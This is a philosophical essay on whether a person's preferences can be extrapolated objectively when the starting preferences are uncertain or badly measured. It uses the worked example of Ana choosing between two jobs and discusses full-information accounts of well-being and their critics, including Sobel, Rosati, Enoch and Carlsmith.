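# Whether preferences can be extrapolated objectively when the starting preferences are uncertain or badly measured

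## What preference extrapolation is and what would make it objective

Preference extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would want if they knew more and had reflected well. Philosophers have used the idea to define a person's good, most directly in full-information accounts, where your good is what you would want, or want yourself to want, if you knew all the relevant facts. The word "extrapolation" owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal about what a very capable AI system should aim at. People also extrapolate preferences in ordinary life, as when a relative decides for an unconscious patient or a friend orders dinner for someone running late.

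Every attempt to extrapolate a person's preferences begins from the ones they have now, called the starting preferences. People report these inaccurately, hold some that conflict, and have not formed any on many matters. These problems raise the question of whether there is still an objective answer to what the person would want.

Preference extrapolation sometimes plainly has a correct answer. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Anyone who passes him the tonic does what he asks but doesn't help him get the drink he wants. Williams separates the man's desire to drink what is in the bottle, which rests on a false belief, from his desire to drink gin, which does not. The man thinks he has a reason to drink what is in the bottle but has none, so a person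 can be wrong about their own reasons. Extrapolating his preference here only means replacing one false belief with a true one, and the result is uncontroversial.

Suppose instead that the bottle does contain gin. The man wants a drink, but he also wants to be someone who has given up drinking. He knows all there is to know about both, so he has no false belief to correct, and it is much less clear what he would want on reflection. He might come to give the resolution more weight, or he might decide that it was always his family's idea and drop it. Williams's account allows either outcome, because it counts as deliberation both asking which of two conflicting desires one gives more weight and imagining an outcome so concretely that one loses the desire for it or gains a new one. But Williams also finds "an essential indeterminacy" in what counts as rational deliberation, with no fixed boundary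 between reasoning and conversion. He thinks this is not a problem for his theory of reasons, but it is more of a problem for anyone who has to act on the answer.

### Preferences and utility functions

Decision theorists define preferences precisely by starting from pairwise comparisons. A person weakly prefers X to Y if they consider X at least as desirable as Y. If these comparisons are complete (every pair has an answer) and transitive (anyone who weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z), then any finite list of options has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options the person prefers. So far, the numbers represent only the order of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this limit with two gambles, each a fair coin toss between two outcomes. If the first gamble's outcomes have utilities 2 and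 4 and the second's have 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

Choices between gambles can show how far apart options are on a utility scale, as well as their order. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can offer them a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

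John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 what a person's preferences must be like for this to work across the board. They must be complete and transitive over lotteries, and they must meet two further conditions:

- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the person's ranking, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if Y is at least as good as X, then replacing X by Y inside a lottery, with everything else the same, never makes the lottery worse.

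Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, so any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, with a positive, much as Fahrenheit relates to Celsius. So no option has an absolute utility, and two people's utilities share no common scale. Two travellers may give identical answers about the three holidays even if one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad of the three.

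The theorem depends on a condition that many people's preferences violate. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so the two answers violate independence, and no utility function yields both. The economist Maurice Allais introduced examples of this kind in the early 1950s. One can treat the pattern as a slip that reflection would remove, or as a sign that the person really does care about certainty, and choosing between these readings is already part of extrapolation.

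Theorists also disagree about what utility numbers mean. *Expected utility* (2002) cites Leonard Savage's 1954 warning against confusing the von Neumann–Morgenstern function with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and Kenneth Arrow's remark that cardinal utility under certainty is "a meaningless concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can either take utility as basic and use it to determine what to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utility function from them. On the second view, a person's utility function summarises their preferences, so it has no basis where they have none.

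### Ana's two jobs

Ana is choosing between two jobs and cares about free time and income. Job A offers 8 units of free time and 4 of income, and job B offers 4 and 8. Ana puts weight w on free time and 1 − w on income, with w between 0 and 1. Job A is worth 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w to her, and job B is worth 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w. A minus B is 8w − 4, so she should take A exactly when w is above 0.5.

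The weight w is meaningful only once the units are set. Suppose a unit of time is three hours a week and a unit of income is $5,000 a year. A unit of time is then worth w/(1 − w) units of income to Ana. At w = 0.5, she would give up $5,000 a year for three more free hours a week, and at w = 0.75, she would give up $15,000. Because w describes a trade between certain outcomes, it is unaffected by the dispute over whether utilities derived from gambles are informative about choices without risk.

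Ana can be wrong about the facts, like the man with the petrol. If job A doesn't really offer the eight units of free time it advertises, she needs better information about the job, but her w need not change. The harder possibility is that w itself would change if she learned and reflected more. Extrapolating Ana's preferences means finding the value w would then have, which takes four steps, each open to doubt.

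1. Measure the starting preferences. An investigator looks at Ana's past choices, or asks her, and estimates w as it stands today. Both sources have known faults. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out, choices are actions while preferences are states of mind, and what people say they prefer may owe something to a wish for privacy or status.
2. Choose an idealisation procedure, the specified change that leads from the starting preferences to the idealised ones. Ana might read both contracts closely, or try each job for a month, or spend a year talking to people who took one or the other. Aron Vallinder, in *Preferences*, the outline of a dissertation on full-information theories, lists what any such choice has to settle: what "full information" is, and in what sense the informed preferences are still the ones the person held before.
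3. Run the procedure. Usually nobody can, so the investigator predicts where it would lead, and the prediction may be wrong. It may also have no single target. If Ana ends up in one place after hearing about burnout first and in another after hearing about poverty in old age first, her reflection shows path dependence.
4. Read off the result. A final w of 0.6 answers the question. Reflection might instead leave Ana with "somewhere around a half", or with preferences that still run in a circle.

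How much these doubts matter depends on the decision. An error of 0.2 is harmless if Ana's idealised w is 0.9 but can do serious damage if it is 0.55.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers themselves mostly idealise by searching for reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles fit together after mutual adjustment. Baumberger and Brun trace the method, as is usual, to Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Goodman was writing about logic. The encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* explains his idea with an example in which philosophers find that some of Aristotle's rules permit inferences nobody will accept, so they amend the rules, and the amended rules in turn change which inferences people make. Rawls applied the method to ethics in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he distinguished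 a narrow form, which only removes irregularities in one's initial judgements, from a wide form, in which one also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them and may change one's mind completely. Ana, for example, might hold the principle that money beyond the rent matters little, but also judge that she was miserable in the year she earned least. She can soften the principle, or she can decide that loneliness made the year miserable. Either revision leaves her consistent, perhaps with a w of 0.45 after the first and 0.65 after the second. Rawls granted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the starting judgements or the course of the reflection may affect where they settle.

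### Three senses of "objective"

"Objective" can mean three things when applied to extrapolation. Determinacy means that the question has a definite answer, so that Ana's w after the procedure either is above 0.5 or is not. Agreement among investigators means that competent people working separately with good evidence would reach the same answer. Independence, the most demanding, means that the answer doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, including Ana's. The boiling point of petrol is independent in this sense.

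Determinacy and agreement can each occur without the other. Ana may have had a definite preference one afternoon ten years ago that left no trace, so no investigator will find it. Or ten investigators may all report a w of 0.6 because they use the same questionnaire, which opens with a page about holidays. They would then agree whether or not Ana had a settled preference.

Objective extrapolation requires determinacy, so that there is something to find, and agreement, so that others can check whether an investigator has found it. It doesn't require independence, and could hardly have it, since it starts from what Ana already cares about. Facts that depend on Ana can still be discovered by other people. For example, whether she likes coriander depends entirely on her, but a competent cook can find out.

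Williams's other main case illustrates the claim that a person can have a reason to act independently of his motives. In Henry James's story, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his existing motives would lead him to enlist, but his family maintain that he has the reason whatever he wants. Williams suspected that such claims are false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of making some other criticism. Someone extrapolating Owen's preferences doesn't need to settle that dispute. If the story is right about Owen, his extrapolated preferences would be against joining the army, even if some truth about family honour held independently of anyone's wishes. Rawls similarly described his own method as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective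 moral truths. Other philosophers, including David Brink, make the further claim that reflective equilibrium is evidence of such truths.

Independence from the investigator's own attitudes does matter. If two investigators choose different idealisation procedures because one admires ambition and the other admires leisure, their answers about Ana will depend on their attitudes as well as hers, and they will disagree even if both calculate correctly.

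### What can be wrong with the starting preferences

Researchers describe starting preferences as noisy, unclear or unstable, and the words cover different troubles with different remedies.

With measurement error, Ana has a definite preference, but the instrument measures it inaccurately. Suppose her w is 0.55, so she should take job A, and a questionnaire gives the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single reading will fall below 0.5, and so favor the wrong job, about 31% of the time. The average of 25 independent readings will do so less than 1% of the time. More data fixes the problem as long as the errors are random. If the questionnaire always reads 0.1 too low, repeating it makes the investigator more confident in the wrong job.

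Underdetermination occurs when several different preferences fit all the evidence of a given kind equally well. Suppose Ana has always taken jobs like B. She might have a w of 0.3 and act on it sensibly, or have a w of 0.7 and reliably misjudge how little energy a demanding job will leave her. Both accounts predict the same choices, so observing another decade of them would not show which is correct, though a different kind of evidence might.

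Indeterminacy is a deeper problem, because there is no fact about which of several preferences the person has or would have. Ana could be described as valuing free time somewhat less than income or somewhat more, and nothing about her makes either description truer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences sorts such gaps by how they can be filled. Some can be filled in only one way, usually because the person has a preference but has not yet noticed it, and reflection is the right treatment for that ignorance. Others can be filled in several ways, and it is "genuinely undetermined" which. Still others cannot be filled at all, as when someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Rationality does not obviously help to close such gaps. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that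 incomplete preferences can be extended to complete ones without breaking rules such as transitivity, and usually many extensions qualify.

The troubles can look alike from the outside. If Ana says that either job will do, she may be indifferent, with w at exactly 0.5, or she may be unable to compare the two. To distinguish these cases, Ruth Chang's small-improvement test adds a modest bonus to job B and repeats the question. Ana should now take B if she was indifferent, but she may still say that either will do if she cannot compare the jobs. The test assumes that she values the bonus, which is one reason it remains controversial.

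An indeterminate preference also does not always make the decision indeterminate. Suppose Ana's w is no more definite than "between 0.4 and 0.6". Then there is no answer to whether she prefers job A or job B. Now add a job C with 8 units of free time and 7 of income. C is worth 7 + w to her, which is more than job B's 8 − 4w whenever w is above 0.2. Every admissible value of w is above 0.2, so C is determinately better than B for her.

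Ana may also be uncertain about what she herself values. Stefan Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021) distinguishes this from uncertainty about facts. In one of his cases, Raphael has a pill and does not know whether it is a painkiller or poison. In another, he knows what the pill does but is unsure whether it would be better to relieve a woman's mild headache or a donkey's much greater pain. Riedener is concerned with moral value, but the distinction also applies to Ana, who may know every term of both contracts and still wonder how much free time matters in a life. For uncertainty about values, Riedener defends weighting the value that each view gives an option by the probability of that view, then choosing the option with the highest total.

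The uniqueness result also creates a problem when we apply the rule to Ana. Suppose she thinks the right weight for her is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8. The difference between the jobs, 8w − 4, is −1.6 on the lower weight and +2.4 on the higher. The average is +0.4, so she should take A. But a utility function is fixed only up to its zero and unit, so we could double all the numbers on the lower-weight view without changing any preference. The difference on that view would then be −3.2 and the average −0.4, so by the same rule she should take B. Riedener counts such comparisons between views among the things his rule must explain, and several philosophers doubt that they mean anything. Besides the probability of each view, Ana needs a common scale for what is at stake on each, and her preferences under either view alone do not supply one.

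## Whether a fully informed self has one set of preferences

Ana is unsure whether her weight on free time should be 0.3 or 0.8. She could ask what she would prefer if she had lived with both the long hours and the small salary and remembered what each was like. Full-information accounts generalise this approach, but they give Ana an answer only if her better-informed self would have a single set of preferences. In the mid-1990s, several philosophers argued that she would not.

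### From Sidgwick to Railton

Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of the account in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), on which a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Sidgwick gives the man "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting what he wants, in a passage quoted in David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Foreseeing the facts is therefore not enough, since someone may know how many night shifts a junior doctor works without foreseeing how the fortieth would feel.

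In 1971, Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. He held that a person's good is the plan they would settle on after reflecting carefully on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan.

In 1979 Richard Brandt described the idealisation procedure as a kind of treatment called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, and at times when they can affect the desire. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or arise from it. For example, a woman bitten by a terrier at four may still want to avoid all dogs at forty. In Brandt's treatment, she would repeatedly picture how few dogs bite. If her wish to avoid them would then fade, it is irrational. Brandt excluded praise, blame and evaluative language from the treatment so that only facts and logic could change the desire.

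Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) begins its criticism of these theories with cases that show their appeal. A thirsty person stops wanting to drink the liquid in a glass when they learn it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when they learn the man is the defence attorney. Loeb's own desire to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case, the information seems to improve the person's desires.

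In 1986, Peter Railton published the formulation that many later critics address. He wrote that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". From that standpoint, the person would also make no cognitive errors and have no lapses of instrumental rationality, the ability to choose effective means to one's ends.

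Railton asks what the fully informed self would want the actual self to want, because the two selves have different needs. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no desire to look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self would like to spend the evening on a difficult problem, but that has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer. Under Railton's formulation, the informed self considers what to want for the labourer, given the labourer's situation.

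How the informed self should form that wish is less clear. Shemmer gives the example of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish reflects his own goals and may have no connection with the neighbour's good. An informed self could likewise want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, and we would conclude that he was perverse rather than that hard work was good for his actual self. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would help, but it would make the definition circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which is what Railton set out to define. The same circularity arises if the informed self, having acquired a taste for fine wine, wishes his actual self everything he himself wants except what the actual self would not enjoy enough to justify the price.

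Shemmer also imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and who then wants his actual self to convert too. An equally well-informed self who had not converted would presumably want something else, so in this case full information does not determine what the informed self would want. Shemmer responds by counting only advice that the informed self could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. The resulting account of well-being is determinate, but Shemmer argues that it conflicts with what people ordinarily count as part of a person's good.

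### Sobel's objections

These difficulties concern what a fully informed self should do with its knowledge. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) questions whether one self could have all that knowledge and still use it to make judgments, and calls the full-information approach "unworkable". Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish four objections in Sobel's paper.

Suppose a well-informed Ana has experienced a great many of the lives open to her. Her outlook changes over time, so there is an informed Ana for each moment, and the one at thirty may recommend job A while the one at sixty recommends job B. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. A defender of the view that informed Ana has one set of preferences could treat one moment as authoritative, but any choice looks arbitrary. Combining the verdicts requires comparing the strength of Ana's preferences at thirty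 with their strength at sixty, and the numbers that represent them share no scale, just as two different people's numbers don't. The defender might instead claim that all the informed Anas would agree, but that is a substantial prediction about human psychology and would need evidence.

The next two objections depend on two premises from Sobel. The first is that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and the second is that experiencing one life can bias her experience of another. His example is a first kiss. To know what each possible first kiss would be like, the informed self would need to experience them all, but she can't experience them all as somebody who has never kissed anyone. If she experiences the lives in sequence, the order affects what each one is like. Ana's year of poverty would feel different after a comfortable decade than after a worse year. This kind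 of path dependence also appears in computer models of reflection.

Sobel treats amnesia as the most plausible remedy. The informed self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and continues until she has lived them all. Then every memory returns at once. Forgetting keeps the other lives from influencing the one she is living, but it also means she can compare them only at the end, from a standpoint she did not occupy in any of them. Suddenly remembering a quiet life in a village, along with several thousand other lives, may be very unlike living it. She might now find it unbearably dull, and nothing guarantees that this judgement is better than the contented one she made at the time.

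Sobel's third objection is that becoming fully informed might drive Ana mad. One can stipulate that her informed self stays sane, but perhaps anyone who stayed sane through that process would be too different from Ana to speak for her.

The fourth objection is that the informed self may find her actual life worthless. After experiencing lives of great knowledge and ability, she might see her ordinary self as we might see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Death can sometimes be good for a person, but Sobel worries that she would reach this verdict by comparing the ordinary life with the perfection she has known, however good the ordinary life was in itself.

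These objections have most force against a theory that must rank every possible life. A defender can drop that requirement and say that one life is better for Ana than another only if all her informed versions prefer it. If some versions prefer job A and others prefer job B, then neither is better for her. But all of them may still prefer job C, which offers as much free time as A and more income, to A. The account then ranks only some pairs of lives. How many it can rank depends on how much the informed versions disagree, which arguments about first kisses cannot establish.

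### Traits that information would change

Ana wishes for what Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), calls a "birds-eye point of view", a single position from which a person takes in all the points of view she would have in her different possible lives. Rosati argues that what a person can appreciate depends on her traits, and that full information would change those traits.

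Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand the discomfort this causes, her fully informed self must be able to empathise with the friends. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive self wants for her, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the pie that an imaginary chocolate-lover would choose. Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and the informed self's advice may not. The woman could deny that the informed person is really her.

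Rosati then argues that a fully informed self may not be possible. Comparing liquorice ice cream with peach is easy because your tastes will be the same whichever you eat. But suppose someone must choose whether to live attentively among other people or stay stubbornly insensitive to them. Her choice will either develop some of her sensibilities or stifle them, and each life requires a certain kind of person to appreciate it fully. To appreciate both, a judge would have to change so completely between them that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

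Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such a judge to be impossible. He thinks she shows only that trying to imagine one leads to hard puzzles. He also notes that her arguments apply only to a self who knows everything about her options, and suggests requiring instead that she know everything she is capable of knowing. This makes the informed self easier to imagine but leaves the boundary of her capacities vague. An obtuse man may be incapable of sympathy this week but capable of some after nursing his father for two years, and the account needs a rule for which capacity counts. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If the blunt woman already wants to become kinder, the sympathetic self's advice connects with something she cares about. But this reply doesn't explain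 why the advice would have authority for a woman who has no such wish.

Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but puts more weight on the quantity of information and the limits of human minds. Learning enough to judge every possible life might take many lifetimes. Brandt required less, counting only the facts available in the person's own time, but Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date. For example, a man who enjoyed cigarettes in 1930 might still have wanted to smoke after learning all the science of his day, even though smoking would kill him at fifty. It is hard to believe that smoking was good for him until later studies showed the harm.

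If we require all the facts instead, no human being could hold them. A defender can imagine Ana with a vast memory and a ten-thousand-year life, which no law of physics rules out. Loeb doubts that we can learn much about a person's good by imagining that the laws of human psychology don't apply. Even if this vast mind has definite preferences, the defender still has to explain why they are Ana's.

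### Experiences nobody can sample in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul raises a related problem about real choices. An epistemically transformative experience teaches you what that experience is like, which you could not learn any other way. A personally transformative experience changes what you value. Becoming a parent may do both. Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, argues that decision theorists can handle both kinds, but that each requires a very different change to the theory.

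Pettigrew has never eaten Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread. He considers a bet on a coin toss in which he would get a slice of toast with Vegemite if the coin lands heads and lose £1 if it lands tails. To calculate the bet's expected utility, he needs the utility he gives to eating the toast, which he cannot know until he has tasted it. He proposes treating his own utility function as one more uncertain fact about the world. Each possible state then includes both how the coin lands and whether he likes Vegemite, such as heads with a liking for it or heads with a dislike of it.

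Suppose doing nothing has a utility of 0, losing £1 has a utility of −1, and the toast has a utility of 4 for someone who likes Vegemite and −1 for someone who does not. If Pettigrew thinks there is a 60% chance that he would like it, the toast is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2 in expectation. The bet is then worth half of 2 plus half of −1, or 0.5, so he should take it. If the chance is only 30%, the toast is worth 0.5 and the bet −0.25, so he should decline. He can decide without learning how Vegemite tastes, because he needs only the probabilities that he would and would not like it.

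That probability has to come from other people's reports, and Paul objects that relying on them makes the choice inauthentic. She compares it to following the dictates of a group whose values you do not share. Pettigrew replies that he consults the reports only to learn about himself. If a survey finds that 70% of parents value being a parent highly, he might give himself a 70% chance of valuing it highly too. But he would drop that figure if he learned that the respondents' tastes were utterly different from his in every other part of life, while someone deferring to the majority would have no reason to drop it.

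This result is reassuring for anyone extrapolating preferences. There is a fact about whether Pettigrew would like Vegemite, and he can gather evidence about it before tasting any. Lacking access to an experience is therefore a measurement problem, and an imperfect estimate may be good enough to act on.

Personally transformative experiences are harder. A woman deciding whether to adopt a child may value time with friends above time with family, and know that adopting would reverse this. Pettigrew calls her values at a given time her local utilities. On his account, she decides by combining the local utilities from each time in her life into a weighted sum.

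Suppose there are only two times, now and later. She now gives adopting a utility of 4 and not adopting 6. If she adopts, her later self will give adopting 7, and if she does not, her later self will still give not adopting 6. Let β be the weight she gives her later self, and 1 − β the weight she gives her present one. Adopting is worth 4(1 − β) + 7β = 4 + 3β, and not adopting is worth 6 whatever β is, so she should adopt only if β is above two thirds. Every number in the calculation describes her except β, and we can use the 7 only if her later utilities are on the same scale as her present ones.

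She might set β by how closely the later self resembles the present one. A left-wing voter could then give little weight to the right-wing opinions she may hold at seventy. But Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong if a person refuses to adopt a child merely because parents have values unlike the values she has now, especially if she finds those values acceptable. Asking which values she would like to have does not help much, since adoption will probably change that too. A third level of preferences raises the same question, and the regress resembles the one Joe Carlsmith finds when people use reflection to choose how to reflect. Pettigrew says that his framework solves the formal problem, but that choosing the weights is a question for philosophy.

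Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who knows exactly how her preferences will change. If she marries, she will prefer to be unmarried, and if she stays unmarried, she will prefer to be married. More information cannot help her, because she already knows everything relevant. Neither preference seems a better measure of her good than the other. Such cases may be rare, but they are possible even for someone with perfect foresight, so full information does not guarantee a stable standard of a person's good.

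### Why idealise?

In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) asks why the informed self's preferences should count at all. His challenge applies to any theory on which a person's idealised responses make something good for them. Sobel (2009) sets out the argument before replying to it.

Enoch argues that full-information theorists have no evident reason to improve people's preferences, except that unimproved ones yield answers the theorists dislike, such as that it would be good for a thirsty man to drink poison. He compares this to checking the time on a watch. Putting in a fresh battery makes sense because the time is independent of the watch, and a watch in better condition is more likely to match it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a fresh battery could not make it more so. Enoch thinks full-information theorists are in this second position because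 they hold that preferences make things good, which leaves no independent good for improved preferences to match.

Enoch considers other reasons that might be given for idealising preferences. One is that idealised preferences fit our judgements about people's good better than actual ones do. But many different theories could be made to fit, so he asks for some further reason to accept this one. Another, due to David Lewis, is that we already imagine an option as fully as we can before deciding whether it would be good for us. Enoch thinks we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He allows that his objection leaves room for philosophers who admit they are revising the ordinary notion of value, and Sobel points out that many defenders of full information describe their project that way.

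Enoch's objection matters for objectivity because we can also use the time, which is independent of the watch, to judge which changes to the watch are repairs. With no such standard for preferences, two investigators who idealise Ana in different ways have no shared test of which procedure is better.

Sobel answers that there is an independent fact to get right, which is what each option would be like, and that this is not a fact about value. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not spoil the first one. They can do this without any view about which flavour ought to win. The test is fair because it shows her accurately what each flavour is like, and her liking determines the result. Sobel says that a desire formed in ignorance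 of an option is for that option only as the person falsely imagines it, and that she can want the option itself once she understands what it is like.

Enoch also claims that a theorist who ties a person's good to her desires should start from the desires she actually has, since otherwise her good may be alien to her. Sobel finds this unconvincing. He argues that if you would love butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it already suits you, and that it would be odd for a traveller to refuse to ask locals about restaurants because the answer might give him desires he does not yet have. Enoch replied again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey argues that both sides overlook the different roles idealisation can play, and that theories of this kind require idealisation, though not of the usual sort.

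Sobel's defence explains why an idealisation procedure should include accurate information and experience. But it depends on the forecast that his 1994 paper argued nobody could have, and he concedes that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot provide that forecast. The ice cream test works because water removes the taste of toothpaste, but nothing similar removes the effects of one childhood or marriage before the next begins. Sobel still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, though he grants that serious objections remain.

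Mark Murphy (1999) drops the idealisation and defends a simple theory on which a person's good depends only on the desires they actually have. He compares full-information accounts with Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people agree on principles without knowing who they are. Critics complained that those people were too abstract to choose anything, and that their agreement could not bind actual people. Murphy notes similar objections to full-information accounts: Sobel argues that our limitations help shape our capacity to value as we do, and Rosati argues that the informed self may lack authority over the actual one.

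A theory without idealisation can still handle some mistaken desires. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, counts only a person's actual intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things wanted for their own sake. An investigator can tell that the man with the petrol wants gin without asking what an idealised version of him would want. Enoch replies that Hubin must explain why intrinsic desires count and other actual desires do not. Hubin's theory also does not solve Ana's problem, because if her actual desires do not fix a weight on free time, a theory built only on them cannot supply one.

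### An ideal self as evidence

Muehlhauser and Williamson treat the ideal self's preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, much as an opinion poll is evidence of who will win an election but doesn't determine the result. Full-information accounts are usually theories of what constitutes a person's good, so they need a clear and plausible answer in every case. A method for finding evidence can still be useful if it leaves some cases open and gets others slightly wrong. Muehlhauser and Williamson are discussing Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which they interpret as a way for an AI system to learn what is good for people, but their point applies equally to a relative deciding for an unconscious patient.

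Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament, adapting an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many simulated versions of Ana start at different times in her life and develop along different paths. Some of them become members of the parliament, where they vote on choices and trade votes with one another. No single version has to live every life or recover from repeated amnesia, so Sobel's second and third objections no longer apply. Voting also combines the members' preferences into one verdict. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament of themselves had voted.

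The verdict depends on which Anas are in the parliament. Suppose five Anas have weights on free time of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. Job A wins by three votes to two. If one of the Anas at 0.7 is replaced by an Ana whose weight is 0.35 after a year in debt, job B wins by the same margin. Muehlhauser and Williamson recognize a version of this problem. If most possible lives would drive Ana mad, choosing members at random could produce a parliament in which most members are mad. They also accept that no member will have the experience to compare all the lives, and that sufficiently detailed simulations might be beings we have obligations to.

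Treating the ideal self as evidence helps with several of the other objections. Rosati's perfect judge may be impossible, but an ideal self can provide useful evidence without knowing everything. The woman without empathy can ignore her sensitive self's wishes and still learn from her how the friends feel. This approach also answers Enoch's challenge, because idealizing the self makes the evidence more reliable, just as a new battery makes a watch more reliable. But Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge that Sobel's fourth objection remains. If every member of the parliament looks down on ordinary lives, the parliament has a systematic bias, and adding members of the same kind will not remove it.

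However, informed preferences can be evidence, and correcting them can make them better evidence, only if there is some fact for them to match. Muehlhauser and Williamson refer to what is of value to the person but don't say what makes it valuable. It could be how much Ana would enjoy each life, or how much friendship and knowledge each life would contain. These facts don't depend on her preferences, so the parliament's verdict could be right or wrong about them. But anyone who accepts this account must give up the idea that Ana's good depends on what she wants. Her informed preferences become one indicator among others, and a direct measure of enjoyment might be more accurate.

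The fact could instead be what Ana would want after ideal reflection. That would restore the link with her preferences, but her good would again consist in what her fully informed self wants, so Sobel's and Rosati's doubts about whether that self has one set of preferences would apply again.

It could also be what she intrinsically wants now, as Murphy and Hubin would prefer. Informed versions of her could then be good witnesses, since someone who has worked both jobs may understand better what the present Ana has wanted all along. But they cannot make her present desires more definite than they are. If those desires determine only that her weight on free time is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the parliament's vote gives 0.55, the extra precision comes from the choice of members and the voting rule.

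## What decides which kind of reflection counts

Suppose an investigator can predict exactly how reflection would change Ana. After a year of talking to burnt-out doctors, she would give free time a weight of 0.7. After a year of talking to people who retired poor, she would give it 0.4. In either case she would hear only true things and be content with her view at the end. The investigator still can't tell her which job to take, because there is not yet a reason to give one year's result more authority than the other's.

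The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises this problem for idealizing subjectivism, his name for the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, the person would want or endorse it after some idealisation procedure. The view covers anything a person might value, including other people's welfare, whereas full-information accounts concern only the person's own good. It is open to Enoch's challenge because it makes value depend on the procedure's result, which leaves no independent fact to check the procedure against. Carlsmith says the view is something like his own best guess, but explains why he doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard.

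### Written goals and tangled attitudes

Carlsmith begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a slot in its design. We can give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence and then check that the slot has not changed. If the improved robot made staples for their own sake, we could say that the upgrade had changed its values, because we can identify those values without watching what the robot does. But an agent like this hardly needs idealising, since anyone can find out what it values by reading the slot.

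Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, though he grants that others may dispute this. Ana has beliefs, habits, loyalties and moods that affect one another, and the procedure is supposed to turn them into something as definite as Clippy's instruction. We can't require the procedure to leave her values unchanged, because her values are whatever it produces. But we do need some restriction on it, because otherwise it could include a surgeon rewiring her brain to make her want to eat bricks.

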